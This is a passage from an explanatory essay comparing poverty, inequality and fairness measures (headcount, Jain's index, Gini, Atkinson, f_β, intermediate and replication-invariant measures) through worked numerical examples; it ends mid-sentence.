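The *poverty headcount*, the share of people with incomes below a poverty line, can fall when income moves from the poorest person to someone less poor. Suppose the line is 10 and four people have 3, 9, 15 and 21, so half of them are poor. If the person with 3 gives 2 to the person with 9, the incomes become 1, 11, 15 and 21. The headcount falls to a quarter, although the poorest person has lost two-thirds of their income. Amartya Sen made this criticism in 1976, and also noted that the headcount stays the same when a poor person gets poorer. A government that wants to lower the headcount at the least cost will help the people just below the line rather than the poorest.

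Sen proposed an index that combines the headcount with how far the poor fall short of the line and how unequal they are among themselves. Even this index falls in the example, from 0.25 to 0.225, because one fewer person counts as poor. A measure that James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed in 1984 does better, rising from 0.125 to 0.2025. It takes each poor person's shortfall as a fraction of the line, squares it and averages the result over the whole population.

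Whether the headcount violates the starvation axiom depends on the poverty line. Suppose two people share one unit. If the line is 0.4, an equal split leaves nobody poor, while (1, 0) leaves one person poor. If the line is 0.6, an equal split leaves both people poor and (1, 0) leaves only one, so a fairness measure based on the headcount would favour (1, 0).

### One user in a hundred

Other measures satisfy the axiom but barely change when somebody gets nothing. If 99 of 100 users get equal amounts and the last gets zero, Jain's index is 0.99. The table compares this allocation with two others among 100 users.

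| Measure | One user has zero, the rest are equal | Fifty have zero, the rest are equal | Half have 0.9, half have 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain's index | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Atkinson index, ε = ½ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| f_β, β = 2 | −∞ | −∞ | −100.5 |

By Jain's index, cutting off one user in a hundred and treating the rest equally is about as fair as giving half the users ten per cent less than the average and the other half ten per cent more. By the Gini coefficient, the first allocation is the more equal of the two. Both results follow correctly from the formulas, which average over people or pairs of people, so one user in a hundred has little effect on the score. An operator that accepts any allocation with a Jain's index of at least 0.95 therefore allows up to five users in every hundred to be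 starved, probably without intending to.

When β is below 1, removing a user who has nothing leaves f_β unchanged, because that user adds 0^(1−β) = 0 to the sum in the formula and the number of users doesn't appear elsewhere in it. At β = −1, for instance, (1, 2, 3, 6, 0) scores 2.88, the same as (1, 2, 3, 6). Jain's index divides by the number of users, so it falls from 0.72 to 0.576 when the fifth user joins. An operator could therefore raise Jain's index, but not f_β, by deleting the starved user from the records.

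This also gives a bound on how many users have nothing. If k users get something, f_β is at most k, and it reaches k only when they all get the same amount. The number with nothing is therefore at most n − f_β. For (1, 2, 3, 6) at β = −1, the bound is 4 − 2.88 = 1.12, so the score alone doesn't rule out that one user has nothing. As β tends to 0, the score tends to 3.32 and the bound to 0.68, so every user must have something. The bound gets tighter as β approaches 1 from below, where f_β approaches the number of users who get anything.

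A user who receives "anything at all" may still receive almost nothing. At β = 0.99, a user with a millionth of the total adds 0.87 to the sum, compared with 0.99 for a user with a third of it. The values of β that are best for counting users with zero therefore do little to detect users with only slightly more.

### When a single zero decides the score

The measures in the last two rows of the table have the opposite fault. With β above 1, the formula raises each share to a negative power, so a share of zero makes the sum infinite and f_β equal to −∞. With ε of 1 or more, the Atkinson index is 1, its worst value, whenever anybody has nothing. Both measures therefore reach their worst value with one starved user and can't get worse with more. An operator who restored service to forty-nine of fifty starved users would see no improvement in either score.

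The gap between the mean and the smallest amount, divided by the mean, is a simpler measure with the same fault. It is 1 whenever anyone has nothing. Tsang and Shehadeh give a condition under which their relative measures, which run from 0 to 1, reach 1 only if one person has everything. The condition is that the measure, before it is divided by the mean, is strictly higher when one person has the whole total than when two people have half each. The gap between the mean and the smallest amount fails this test because, for four people, it is a quarter of the total in both cases.

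Zeros are common in real data, since a user may be offline or a person may report no income to a survey. Analysts sometimes replace zeros with a small number so that these measures give a usable value, but the choice of number can determine the result. If 99 people have 1 each and an analyst replaces the last person's zero with 0.01, the Atkinson index with ε = 2 is 0.49. With 0.0001 instead, it is 0.99.

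With ε = 1 the index rises far more slowly, and is only 0.08 when the last person has 0.0001. It reaches 0.5 only when that person's amount falls to about 3 × 10⁻³¹, yet it is 1 when the amount is exactly zero. So a measure can take its maximum value when one person has nothing and still barely change when that person has almost nothing. Reporting how many people are below a stated minimum, next to an index of the overall spread, would be more informative, as long as nobody then tries to improve the count alone.

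### When equal shares save nobody

Suppose two people have one unit of food between them and each needs 0.6 to survive. An equal split starves both, while giving all the food to one person, (1, 0), saves that person. The starvation axiom still requires a fairness measure to rate the equal split at least as highly as (1, 0), which makes this example the strongest objection to the axiom.

One reply is that food is the wrong thing to measure. Moulin's *Fair Distribution* converts each person's amount into an index of its benefit to them, such as how far their food meets their nutritional needs, from 0 for starvation to 1 for full satisfaction. If the index is 1 for anyone with at least 0.6 units and 0 for anyone with less, the equal split becomes (0, 0) and the unequal one stays at (1, 0). These lists have different totals, so the axiom no longer applies. The objection is therefore a reason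 not to apply the axiom to food, but it doesn't rule out applying it to survival.

I don't think this reply is enough by itself. Nobody in (0, 0) has more than anybody else, so a measure of inequality alone still gives no reason to save one person.

Any measure for such cases must account for how well people's needs are met as well as how evenly. *On the Measurement of Need-based Justice II* (Springhorn, 2024) takes up this problem. An earlier article measured need-based justice for single individuals, and this one sets out conditions for a measure that combines the individual results.

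Another reply is that the axiom can be right about fairness without settling what to do. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and that other considerations can outweigh fairness. On this view, an equal split of the food can be perfectly fair and still be a terrible choice. This is a good defence of the axiom as a condition on fairness measures, but it also means that nobody should maximise such a measure without checking what happens to the people involved.

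The two people could also toss a coin for the food.

| Option | Expected food | Chance of survival | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split equally | (½, ½) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Give everything to the first person | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Toss a coin | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | 1 |

The coin toss saves as many people as favouring the first person does, and it gives both the same chance. If we apply the starvation axiom to chances of survival, the coin toss is at least as fair as favouring the first person, because (½, ½) is at least as fair as (1, 0). Expected food is the same for the coin toss as for the split that kills both people, so it can't distinguish between them. Judging only the final allocation can't show why the toss is fairer, because one person ends up with everything whether or not a coin was tossed.

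The economist Peter Diamond used this kind of example in 1967 against John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Harsanyi assumed that society's preferences obey the rules of expected utility. If society is indifferent about which of the two people lives, those rules make it indifferent between choosing one outright and tossing a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, and concluded that one of the rules, the sure-thing principle, was acceptable for individual choices but not for social ones. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that the loser dies either way. They disagree about whether having had a chance is worth anything to the loser.

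### Criteria that change in a crisis

A coin toss is less attractive when one person would benefit much more than the other, as often happens in hospitals. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) begin *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* with the rules for such cases. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but New York's 2015 guidelines for ventilators in a pandemic aim to save the most lives, and Italian guidance on intensive-care beds during COVID-19 was similar.

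Suppose a weak patient has a 0.1 chance of survival, a strong patient has a 0.5 chance, and the only ventilator would double the chance of whoever gets it. Treating the strong patient raises the average chance from 0.3 to 0.55. Treating the weak patient raises the average only to 0.35, but lifts the lower chance from 0.1 to 0.2. A utilitarian would treat the strong patient because that gives the higher average, while a Rawlsian (after the philosopher John Rawls) would treat the weak one because that helps the worst-off person.

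Echenique and colleagues let the balance between the two depend on how well off society is. In their simplest version, welfare v solves

v = (1 − v) · mean + v · minimum

so the weight on the worst-off person is the level of welfare itself. The definition looks circular, but it has a single solution, v = mean / (1 + mean − minimum). When welfare is low the criterion is nearly utilitarian, and as welfare rises it becomes more Rawlsian.

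The axiom behind this is *downwards homotheticity*: if society prefers an unequal outcome to an equal one, it must still do so when everyone's utility shrinks by the same factor. A preference for the equal outcome, however, may flip. For two people, (0.8, 0.4) has a welfare of 0.5, so society prefers (0.52, 0.52). After halving everything, (0.4, 0.2) has a welfare of 0.273, so society prefers it to (0.26, 0.26). The paper also studies the opposite axiom, *upwards homotheticity*, under which the worst-off count for more as welfare falls, and applies it to educational spending and income inequality. There is no mathematical reason to choose one axiom over the other, but someone who thinks that inequality hurts most when everyone is poor will prefer the upwards version.

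This criterion for emergencies satisfies the starvation axiom, giving a welfare of ½ for (½, ½) and 1/3 for (1, 0). In the food example, applying it to the chances of survival gives 0 for the equal split, 1/3 for saving the first person and ½ for the coin toss, which seems the right order.

It works less well with many patients. Suppose there are ventilators for 10 per cent of them. If 9 per cent of the patients are weak, the best policy treats every weak patient. If 11 per cent are weak, it gives all the ventilators to strong patients. The minimum stays at 0.1 as long as one weak patient goes without, so treating most of the weak doesn't raise it. Measures that a single zero decides have the same fault. Replacing the minimum with the average for the worst-off tenth of patients removes the sudden switch at this point. With 11 per cent weak, treating weak patients first then gives a welfare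 of 0.365, against 0.360 for treating the strong.

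## Scale invariance and its rivals

The transfer principle and the starvation axiom compare allocations with the same total. Most practical comparisons involve different totals, because economies grow and operators add capacity, so a measure also needs a rule for how it responds when everybody gets more. The usual rule is *scale invariance*, which requires that multiplying every amount by the same positive number c leaves the measure unchanged, so I(cx) = I(x). Engineers call this homogeneity of degree zero. All six measures in the opening table satisfy it, because they depend only on ratios such as xᵢ/μ.

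People defend scale invariance with two arguments that are easy to confuse. The unit argument is about bookkeeping, since an income distribution doesn't become more unequal when a statistician records it in cents instead of dollars. The growth argument is a value judgement that inequality stays the same if everyone's real income doubles, and questionnaire respondents are divided over it. Changing the unit and doubling real incomes both multiply every recorded income by a constant, so no formula can treat them differently.

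In 2007 the economist Buhong Zheng proposed *unit consistency*, a condition that addresses only the unit argument. It requires that rankings stay the same when the unit changes: if x is less unequal than y in dollars, it must also be less unequal in cents or rupees. The measure's values may change. Subramanian (2016), in *Inequality, Poverty, Two Invariance Conditions, and a Product Rule*, points out that the standard deviation satisfies this condition, since switching from dollars to cents multiplies it by 100 for every distribution. The variance does too, since the same switch multiplies it by 10,000.

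Every scale-invariant measure is unit-consistent, as *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* notes, but some unit-consistent measures are not scale-invariant, so justifying scale invariance also requires the growth argument. In *Una reflexión sobre las medidas de desigualdad intermedias*, Del Río and Alonso-Villar (2007) think that applied economists have relied on scale-invariant measures mainly because they are independent of units. If so, many of those economists accepted a view about growth that they didn't need. A practical advantage of scale invariance is that readers can compare Gini coefficients from two countries without an exchange rate. *Some axiomatics of inequality measurement, with specific reference to intermediate indices* (2017) proposes an axiom stricter than unit consistency but weaker than scale invariance.

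### Equal percentages or equal amounts

The main rival is *translation invariance*, which requires that adding the same amount to everyone leave the measure unchanged. Economists call translation-invariant measures *absolute* and scale-invariant ones *relative*. Doubling (1, 2, 3, 6) to (2, 4, 6, 12) keeps the Gini coefficient at 0.333 but doubles the mean absolute difference from 2 to 4. Adding 3 to each amount instead gives (4, 5, 6, 9), which has the same total of 24. This keeps the mean absolute difference at 2 but lowers the Gini coefficient to 0.167.

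Kolm argued for absolute measures in 1976, using the example of the Grenelle agreement of 1968, which ended a general strike in France with a 13 per cent pay rise for everyone. A labourer earning 80 a month got about 10 more, and an executive earning 800 got about 100 more. No relative measure of inequality changed, but the radicals who had started the protests thought the agreement had made France more unequal. Kolm called relative measures "rightist" and absolute ones "leftist".

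These labels fit only when incomes are growing. Taking one unit from each person in (1, 2, 3, 6) leaves (0, 1, 2, 5), where the average gap is still 2 but the poorest person has nothing. In Subramanian's starker example, an absolute measure rates two people with one million and two million as no less unequal than a destitute person and a millionaire. A supporter of absolute measures can answer that destitution should be recorded by a poverty measure instead. That seems fair, but it means nobody should use an absolute measure alone in a recession.

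Subramanian also argues that scale invariance and translation invariance each conflict with something more basic. In a society of two, inequality should rise when the richer person gains, yet scale invariance makes (0, 1) and (0, 100) equally unequal. This conflict needn't arise if the poorer person has something. For example, going from (1, 50) to (1, 100) raises the Gini coefficient from 0.480 to 0.490. Subramanian's objection to translation invariance is that it makes (0, 1) as unequal as (99, 100), which is almost the same as (100, 100). But whether a gap of one unit is negligible depends on what one unit buys. The standard deviation, which is translation invariant, is also 0.5 for both unequal pairs and falls continuously to 0 as (99, 100) approaches (100, 100).

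No useful measure can satisfy both scale invariance and translation invariance. If we divide (1, 2, 3, 6) by 1,000 and add 2.997 to each amount, we get (2.998, 2.999, 3, 3.003). A measure that satisfied both conditions would give this nearly equal list the same value as the original. Dividing by larger numbers, and adding enough to keep the mean at 3, brings the list as close to (3, 3, 3, 3) as we like, so a continuous measure would have to give the original the same value as a perfectly equal list.

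### Compromise measures

An *intermediate* or *centrist* measure rises when all incomes grow by the same percentage and falls when they all grow by the same amount. One way to compare the proposals is to ask how each would divide 12 more units among the people with incomes of 1, 2, 3 and 6 without changing inequality.

| Rule | New allocation | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | (2, 4, 6, 12) | 0.333 |
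| Bossert and Pfingsten, halfway | (2.5, 4.25, 6, 11.25) | 0.292 |
| Del Río and Ruiz-Castillo, halfway | (3, 4.5, 6, 10.5) | 0.250 |
| Krtscha | (3.17, 4.59, 6, 10.24) | 0.236 |
| Translation invariance | (4, 5, 6, 9) | 0.167 |

In 1990, Walter Bossert and Andreas Pfingsten proposed a rule with a parameter m between 0 and 1. Under this rule, inequality stays the same when each person's extra income is proportional to m·xᵢ + (1 − m), where xᵢ is that person's original income. The rule is scale invariance when m = 1 and translation invariance when m = 0. If four people have incomes of 1, 2, 3 and 6 and m = ½, the extra amounts are in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 3.5, so the poorest person gets 1.5 of 12 extra units.

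The term 1 − m is a sum of money, so its effect depends on the currency unit. If we state the same incomes in cents, as (100, 200, 300, 600), the extra amounts are in the ratio 50.5 : 100.5 : 150.5 : 300.5. The poorest person now ends up with 2.01 instead of 2.50, and the halfway rule is almost the same as scale invariance. Growth has the same effect as a change of unit, so the rule also moves closer to the relative view as a society gets richer.

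Changing the unit of income can change which of two distributions an index ranks as more unequal. One of Bossert and Pfingsten's indices adds (1 − m)/m to every income and then computes the Atkinson index with ε = 1, up to a constant factor. For two people, the ranking depends only on the ratio of the adjusted incomes, and a larger ratio means more inequality. With m = ½ and incomes in euros, (1, 3) becomes (2, 4), with a ratio of 2, and (10, 25) becomes (11, 26), with a ratio of 2.36, so (10, 25) is more unequal. In cents the ratios are 2.98 and 2.50, so (1, 3) is more unequal. Del Río and Alonso-Villar report that every index built on Bossert and Pfingsten's intermediate invariance condition violates unit consistency, the requirement that rankings not depend on the unit of income.

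A defender could treat the added amount as real money, say 1,000 euros at current prices, and convert it along with the incomes. The rankings would then stay the same when the currency changed, but someone would have to choose the amount and justify it. The same is true of Kolm's own centrist indices, because one of their two parameters is an amount added to incomes and must be similar in size to them.

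Coral del Río and Javier Ruiz-Castillo avoided the problem in 2000 by fixing a reference distribution. If the reference is (1, 2, 3, 6), their rule distributes half of the 12 new units in its proportions and half in equal amounts, which gives the third row of the table in any currency. But the rule only compares distributions whose gaps are in the same proportions as those of the reference, so it can't compare (1, 2, 3, 6) with (0.5, 3.5, 4, 4). Del Río and Ruiz-Castillo used Lorenz dominance to overcome this limit in a study of Spain between 1980 and 1990. Del Río and Alonso-Villar later fixed only how far the reference is from equality, which allows more comparisons and yields a unit-consistent family of indices.

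Manfred Krtscha's "fair compromise" of 1994 divides the new income one small unit at a time. Half of each unit goes out in proportion to current incomes and half in equal amounts, and the proportions are then updated before the next unit. When the mean rises by one per cent, everyone's distance from the mean therefore grows by half a per cent, so these distances grow with the square root of the mean. The variance then grows in proportion to the mean, and the quantity that stays constant is

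K(x) = variance / mean

The variance divided by the mean is 3.5/3 = 1.17 for (1, 2, 3, 6). It equals the standard deviation multiplied by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Subramanian notes that the product of any absolute measure and any relative one is intermediate, because equal percentage growth raises only the absolute factor and equal additions lower only the relative factor.

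Krtscha's measure is unit-consistent, but it doesn't stay intermediate between relative and absolute measures. If the total in the running example grew a hundredfold, keeping K at 1.17 would require incomes of (280, 290, 300, 330), with a Gini coefficient of 0.033. The poorest person's income would have to rise from a sixth of the richest person's to 85 per cent of it. Zheng (2004), in *On Intermediate Measures of Inequality*, found that all the intermediate measures then in existence share this fault, each tending towards either a relative or an absolute measure after repeated inequality-neutral changes.

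Zheng's 2007 family of unit-consistent measures that can be decomposed by group has two parameters. Its simplest branch is the variance divided by the mean raised to a power b, which gives an absolute measure at b = 0, Krtscha's measure at b = 1 and a relative measure at b = 2. On this branch b has a clear economic meaning, though Del Río and Alonso-Villar object that the parameters of the full family do not. If the mean grows by one per cent, gaps may widen by b/2 per cent without inequality rising, so choosing b means deciding how much wider the gaps may get.

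### World income since 1975

Whether global inequality has risen or fallen in recent decades depends on whether it is measured in relative or absolute terms. Niño-Zarazúa, Roope and Tarp (2017), in *Global Inequality*, estimated inequality among all the world's people from 1975 to 2010. In their VoxEU article, they report that the Gini coefficient fell from 0.739 to 0.631. It fell because average incomes in different countries moved closer together, mainly through growth in China and India, and this outweighed rising inequality within countries. But the absolute Gini coefficient and the standard deviation rose considerably over the same period. Krtscha's measure and an intermediate version of the Gini coefficient also rose.

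Relative inequality can fall while absolute inequality rises. Suppose one country's income per person doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 while another's grows by ten per cent, from 40,000 to 44,000. The richer country had 40 times as much income per person and now has 22 times as much, but the gap has grown from 39,000 to 42,000.

The absolute Gini coefficient is the ordinary one times mean income, so it can rise while the ordinary one falls if incomes grow enough. The Gini coefficient in 2010 was 85 per cent of its 1975 value, so the absolute version rises if average income grows by more than 17 per cent over the 35 years, or slightly less than half a per cent a year. Any period of ordinary growth would exceed that rate, so the rise in absolute inequality is weak evidence that the world's economy became less fair to the poor. The rise does mean that the gaps between people's standards of living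 widened on average, which the falling Gini coefficient does not show.

Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues conclude that absolute inequality can't return to its 1975 level unless countries' average incomes converge further. Krtscha's measure could return to its 1975 level at today's average incomes, but only with dramatic reforms to reduce inequality within most countries.

The same disagreement appears within a single rich country. In *On the Measurement of Intermediate Inequality*, Azpitarte and Alonso-Villar (2014) found that relative inequality among Australian-born people fell between 1999 and 2003, while most centrist standards showed a rise.

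### Inequality as a penalty

A unit-consistent measure ranks distributions by inequality the same way in any unit, but a formula that combines the measure with another quantity may not preserve its ranking when the unit changes. Wei considers a welfare formula that multiplies total utility by one minus the variance. The list (2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) has a total of 7 and a variance of 0.139, so its welfare is 6.03, compared with 6 for (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). After both lists are multiplied by ten, the first list's variance is 13.9 and its welfare is −902, compared with 60 for the equal list. Wei finds similar reversals with the standard deviation and the range, and concludes that such measures are unsuitable for this role. With the Gini coefficient in place of the variance, the unequal list has higher welfare both before scaling (6.17 to 6) and after (61.7 to 60).

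The fault lies in the combination, because the variance alone ranks the two lists the same way at either scale. Subtracting the variance from the pure number 1 only makes sense if the variance is multiplied by a conversion factor that changes with the unit. If multiplying by ten just changes the unit, the factor should fall from 1 to 1/100, which restores the original ranking. If people really are ten times better off, the factor stays at 1, and the formula oddly implies that inequality can make a richer society worse than one with nothing. Total utility minus the standard deviation avoids this problem because both terms grow tenfold.

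Planners face this issue when they balance fairness against efficiency. In the models of Tsang and Shehadeh, a planner might choose sites for clinics by minimising total travel time plus γ times a measure of how unevenly travel times fall on patients. If the measure is absolute and in hours, switching to minutes multiplies both terms by 60 and the best sites stay the same. If it is relative, only the total travel time is multiplied by 60, so the same γ can lead to different sites. Tsang and Shehadeh suggest that absolute measures may suit these models better, and that either kind works if the planner instead sets an upper limit on unfairness. They see no consensus on which kind to prefer.

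*Convex fairness measures* are an axiomatised class of absolute measures. A lower value is fairer, so they are inequality measures in the terms used here. They satisfy normalisation and symmetry, and doubling every amount doubles the measure. They are also *convex*, which means that if we average two lists person by person, the resulting list's score is never higher than the average of the two lists' scores.

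Translation invariance follows from these conditions. If φ is the measure, x is any list of amounts and t is a list that gives everybody the same amount, then convexity and the doubling condition together imply φ(x + t) ≤ φ(x) + φ(t), and φ(t) is zero by normalisation. So adding the same amount to everyone can't raise unfairness. Subtracting it can't raise unfairness either, so the value doesn't change. Convexity and symmetry also imply the weak transfer principle, because an equalising transfer produces a weighted average of the original list and the same list with two people's amounts swapped.

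Tsang and Shehadeh prove that every measure in the class is the largest of a set of rank-weighted sums, like those in their earlier theorem. For four people, the greatest distance from the mean is the larger of two such sums. The weights (−¼, −¼, −¼, ¾) give the distance from the mean up to the richest person, and (−¾, ¼, ¼, ¼) give the distance down to the poorest. For (1, 2, 3, 6), the sums are 3 and 2, so the measure is 3.

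### What a scale-invariant score leaves out

A relative measure can't register that everyone has more. Two users with 1 megabit per second each and two users with 100 each get the same score, so an operator could switch off most of a network's capacity without any loss of measured fairness. Lan contrasts such scores with the *α-fair utility* that network engineers maximise, which always rises when a user gets more:

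U_α(x) = Σ xᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α)

for α above zero, except that at α = 1 it is Σ ln xᵢ. This is the function behind the objectives in the earlier example of the row of links.

The α-fair utility contains a scale-invariant score. Let T be the total and sᵢ = xᵢ/T each user's share, so that Σ xᵢ^(1−α) = T^(1−α) · Σ sᵢ^(1−α). The sum of powers of the shares is what f_β has inside its bracket when β = α, and f_β raises it to the power 1/α. Undoing that power gives

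Σ xᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α) = |f_α(x)|^α · (Σ xᵢ)^(1−α) / (1 − α)

The first factor depends only on the shares, and the rest depends only on the total. For (1, 2, 3, 6) with α = 2, the left side is −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6) = −2. On the right, f₂ ≈ −4.90 and its square is 24, so the product is 24 · (1/12) / (−1) = −2.

At α = 1 the factorisation fails, because f₁ is just the number of users. The utility splits into a sum instead, Σ ln xᵢ = n · (ln μ − MLD), where μ is average throughput and MLD is the mean log deviation. Proportional fairness therefore trades off ln μ against MLD.

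In their 2010 paper, Lan and colleagues also gave a second set of axioms, designed to take account of efficiency and limits on capacity. It drops homogeneity and keeps versions of the other four axioms. The resulting family, as Joe-Wong and colleagues write it, is

f_{β,λ}(x) = f_β(x) · (Σ xᵢ)^λ

The exponent λ sets the emphasis on efficiency, and λ = 0 restores scale invariance. In his later encyclopedia article, Lan keeps homogeneity as an axiom but lets its degree vary, so that multiplying all amounts by c multiplies the score by c^(1/λ). His λ is therefore the reciprocal of the λ in the formula above. Every measure in the family is unit-consistent, since a change of unit multiplies all scores by the same positive number. Network engineers wanted a score that rewards throughput, and in effect they arrived at the economists' weaker condition.

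The α-fair utility ranks allocations in the same way as f_{β,λ} with β = α and λ = (1 − α)/α. At β = ½, this λ equals 1, and the score is (Σ √xᵢ)², which rises whenever someone gets more and nobody gets less. If β stays at ½ but λ is 0.2, moving from (1, 1, 1, 9) to (1, 1, 1, 10) lowers the score from 4.93 to 4.88, although nobody loses. For any λ below 1, a similar case exists with enough users. The α-fair utility therefore gives efficiency just enough weight to guarantee that the score never falls when someone gains and nobody loses. The same is true at every other positive β except 1.

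This also complicates the engineers' saying that a larger α is fairer. Lan remarks that it is unclear what it means to call α = 3 fairer than α = 2. Raising α from 2 to 3 changes both the kind of fairness, through β, and the exponent on the total, λ, which falls from −1/2 to −2/3. Since f_β is negative in this range, a more negative λ rewards a larger total more. The α-fair utility is higher for (2, 4, 6, 12) than for (3, 3, 3, 3) at α = 2, 3 and 4, and is higher for the equal split only by α = 5.

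## Changes in population size

The axioms so far compare allocations among the same number of people, since transfers, changes of currency and swaps of places all leave that number unchanged. A measure could satisfy all of them while using the Gini coefficient for four people and the Theil index for five, and its values for the two groups would not be comparable. Comparing groups of different sizes, such as the populations of India and Luxembourg or a network's users at noon and at midnight, requires a further axiom.

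The usual rule is *replication invariance*, which economists also call the population principle. It goes back to Dalton's 1920 paper. Merging identical copies of a population must leave the measure unchanged, so I(x, x, …, x) = I(x). For example, (5, 10) and (5, 10, 5, 10) must have the same measured inequality.

Copying lets us compare lists of any two lengths. To compare (1, 3) with (1, 2, 3), we take three copies of the first list and two of the second, which gives (1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). Transferring one unit from a person with 3 to a person with 1 turns the first of these into the second. Any measure that satisfies replication invariance, anonymity and the transfer principle must therefore be lower for (1, 2, 3) than for (1, 3). The Gini coefficient, for example, falls from 0.250 to 0.222. By the same argument, adding a person with exactly the mean amount lowers inequality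 unless everyone was already equal.

All six measures in the opening table satisfy replication invariance because they average over people or over pairs of people. The Gini coefficient compares each person with themselves once, and some statisticians leave out those comparisons when they work with small samples. Their version violates replication invariance, since it is 0.5 for (1, 3) but 0.333 for (1, 3, 1, 3). Its advantage is that it reaches 1 whenever one person has everything, while the ordinary Gini coefficient of (0, 1) is only 0.5.

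Replication invariance is also a value judgement. In (0, 1), one person owns everything, while in a million copies of that society, a million people own everything between them and none of them can dictate terms to the rest. Someone who dislikes inequality because it gives a few people power over the others has a reason to call the small society more unequal. Someone who adds up Temkin's complaints has a reason to call the larger society more unequal, since (1, 3) contains one complaint of 2 and (1, 3, 1, 3) contains two. Both views conflict with Dalton's rule, under which inequality depends only on the proportion of people who have each amount.

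### The saturation axiom

Lan and co-authors handle changes in the number of users with the *saturation axiom* rather than replication invariance. The axiom concerns only equal splits. If f(1ₙ) is the fairness of an equal split among n users, the ratio f(1ₙ₊₁)/f(1ₙ) must tend to one as n grows.

Copying (1, 3) into (1, 3, 1, 3) leaves Jain's index at 0.8 but doubles f_β, which goes from 1.6 to 3.2 at β = −1. In general, k copies divide every share by k and put k times as many terms in the sum, so the bracket in the formula is multiplied by k^β, and the outer power turns this factor into k. The saturation axiom permits such growth because it requires only that, for equal splits, the ratio of the score for n + 1 users to the score for n users approach 1 as n grows. For β below 1, an equal split among n users scores n, so the ratio is (n + 1)/n, which is 1.25 for the fifth user and 1.01 for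 the 101st. A score of 2ⁿ would violate the axiom because each new user would double it.

Replication invariance is a stronger condition than the saturation axiom. It gives every equal split the same score, so the ratio in the saturation axiom is always exactly one, provided that score isn't zero. The converse fails because f_β satisfies the saturation axiom but is not replication invariant. Economists' inequality measures are zero at equality, which makes the ratio 0/0, so the axiom doesn't apply to them unless they are converted into fairness measures.

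*Fairness Is an Emergent Self-Organized Property of the Free Market for Labor* (2010), which applies the axioms to salaries, overstates saturation by paraphrasing it as the requirement that the fairness of equal allocations eventually stop depending on the number of employees. An equal split among a million employees scores 1,000,000, and each additional employee raises the score by one, so only the percentage change shrinks toward zero.

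It is hard to see why anyone would hold the saturation axiom as a belief about fairness, and Tsang and Shehadeh describe it as a technical condition that is not otherwise known as an axiom for fairness measures. Lan and co-authors need it to fix the scale of the measure, so that their uniqueness theorem goes through. Suppose mn users share equally and an analyst sorts them into m groups of n. Under the partition axiom, the fairness of the whole is then the fairness of m equal groups times the fairness of n equal users, so

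f(1ₘₙ) = f(1ₘ) · f(1ₙ)

This equation excludes 2ⁿ but still allows irregular scores. For example, f(1₃) could be 5 while f(1ₚ) = p for every other prime p. Eight equal users would then score 8, nine would score 25 and ten would score 10. Saturation rules this out because the ratio does not converge. By a theorem Paul Erdős proved in 1946, the only positive solutions that also satisfy saturation are powers, f(1ₙ) = nʳ. The exponent r is a choice of scale, and r = 1 gives the effective number of users.

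This choice distorts comparisons between groups of different sizes. At β = −1, the unequal list (1, 3, 1, 3) scores 3.2 and an equal split among three users scores 3, so the larger group looks fairer despite its unequal split. Above β = 1, where scores are negative, an equal split among four users scores −4 and an equal split among two scores −2, so the larger group looks less fair. Dividing f_β by the number of users removes both problems, and at β = −1 the result is Jain's index.

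The same care is necessary when the entries in the list are points in time instead of users. Lan and Chiang extend their theory to allocations that vary over time. If an engineer lists one user's throughput every second instead of every two seconds, and the throughput changes slowly, the new list is roughly two copies of the old one. Jain's index barely changes, but f_β roughly doubles even though the network is the same.

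### Concentration and inequality

Some measures should change with the number of people or firms. The *Herfindahl index*, which competition authorities use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared market shares. For n equal firms it is 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.1 for ten. The authorities need a measure that distinguishes these two markets, since customers usually have more to fear from two firms than from ten.

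Suppose four firms have a quarter of the market each. Two of them merge, and later the other two do the same.

| Market shares | Herfindahl index | f_β, β = −1 | Jain's index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 0.375 | 2.67 | 0.889 | 0.167 |
| ½, ½ | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Concentration rises with each merger and doubles overall. Inequality rises with the first merger and returns to zero with the second.

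The Herfindahl index equals (1 + 2·GE(2))/n, so for a fixed number of firms it ranks markets in the same order as GE(2). *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) restates a 1984 theorem by Anthony Shorrocks that covers this case. Under the theorem, any scale-invariant measure that can be computed from the sizes, means and inequality levels of two subgroups is a transformation of some GE(α). The transformation may depend on the number of people, but then the measure violates replication invariance.

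At β = −1, f_β is the reciprocal of the Herfindahl index, so it also mixes evenness with the number of users. Lan remarks that statisticians sometimes call such measures diversity indices, which is a fitting name. For β < 1, f_β is e raised to the power of the *Rényi entropy* of order 1 − β, a measure of uncertainty that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi derived from axioms around 1960. Uncertainty should grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, since a die is harder to predict than a coin. But it is much less obvious that fairness should grow with the number of equally treated users. f_β is useful to an operator who wants to know how many people a network serves well, but Jain's index is the better choice for checking whether the network treats them alike.

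### Discounting by rank

Replication can also test measures of welfare. One way to give priority to the worse off is to rank people from poorest to richest and discount each person's utility according to their place in the ranking. With a discount factor d between 0 and 1, welfare is

W(x) = x₁ + d·x₂ + d²·x₃ + …

where x₁ is the lowest utility. With d = 0.9, (1, 10) has a welfare of 1 + 9 = 10 and (2, 2) has a welfare of 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, so (1, 10) is much better.

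Wei proves that copying can reverse such a ranking. The original order still holds with 19 copies of each list. With 20 copies, twenty people with 1 and twenty with 10 have a welfare of 19.46, while forty people with 2 have 19.70.

The reason is that the twenty people with 10 now stand behind twenty others in the ranking instead of one. If λ is the number of copies, the welfare of the copied population is

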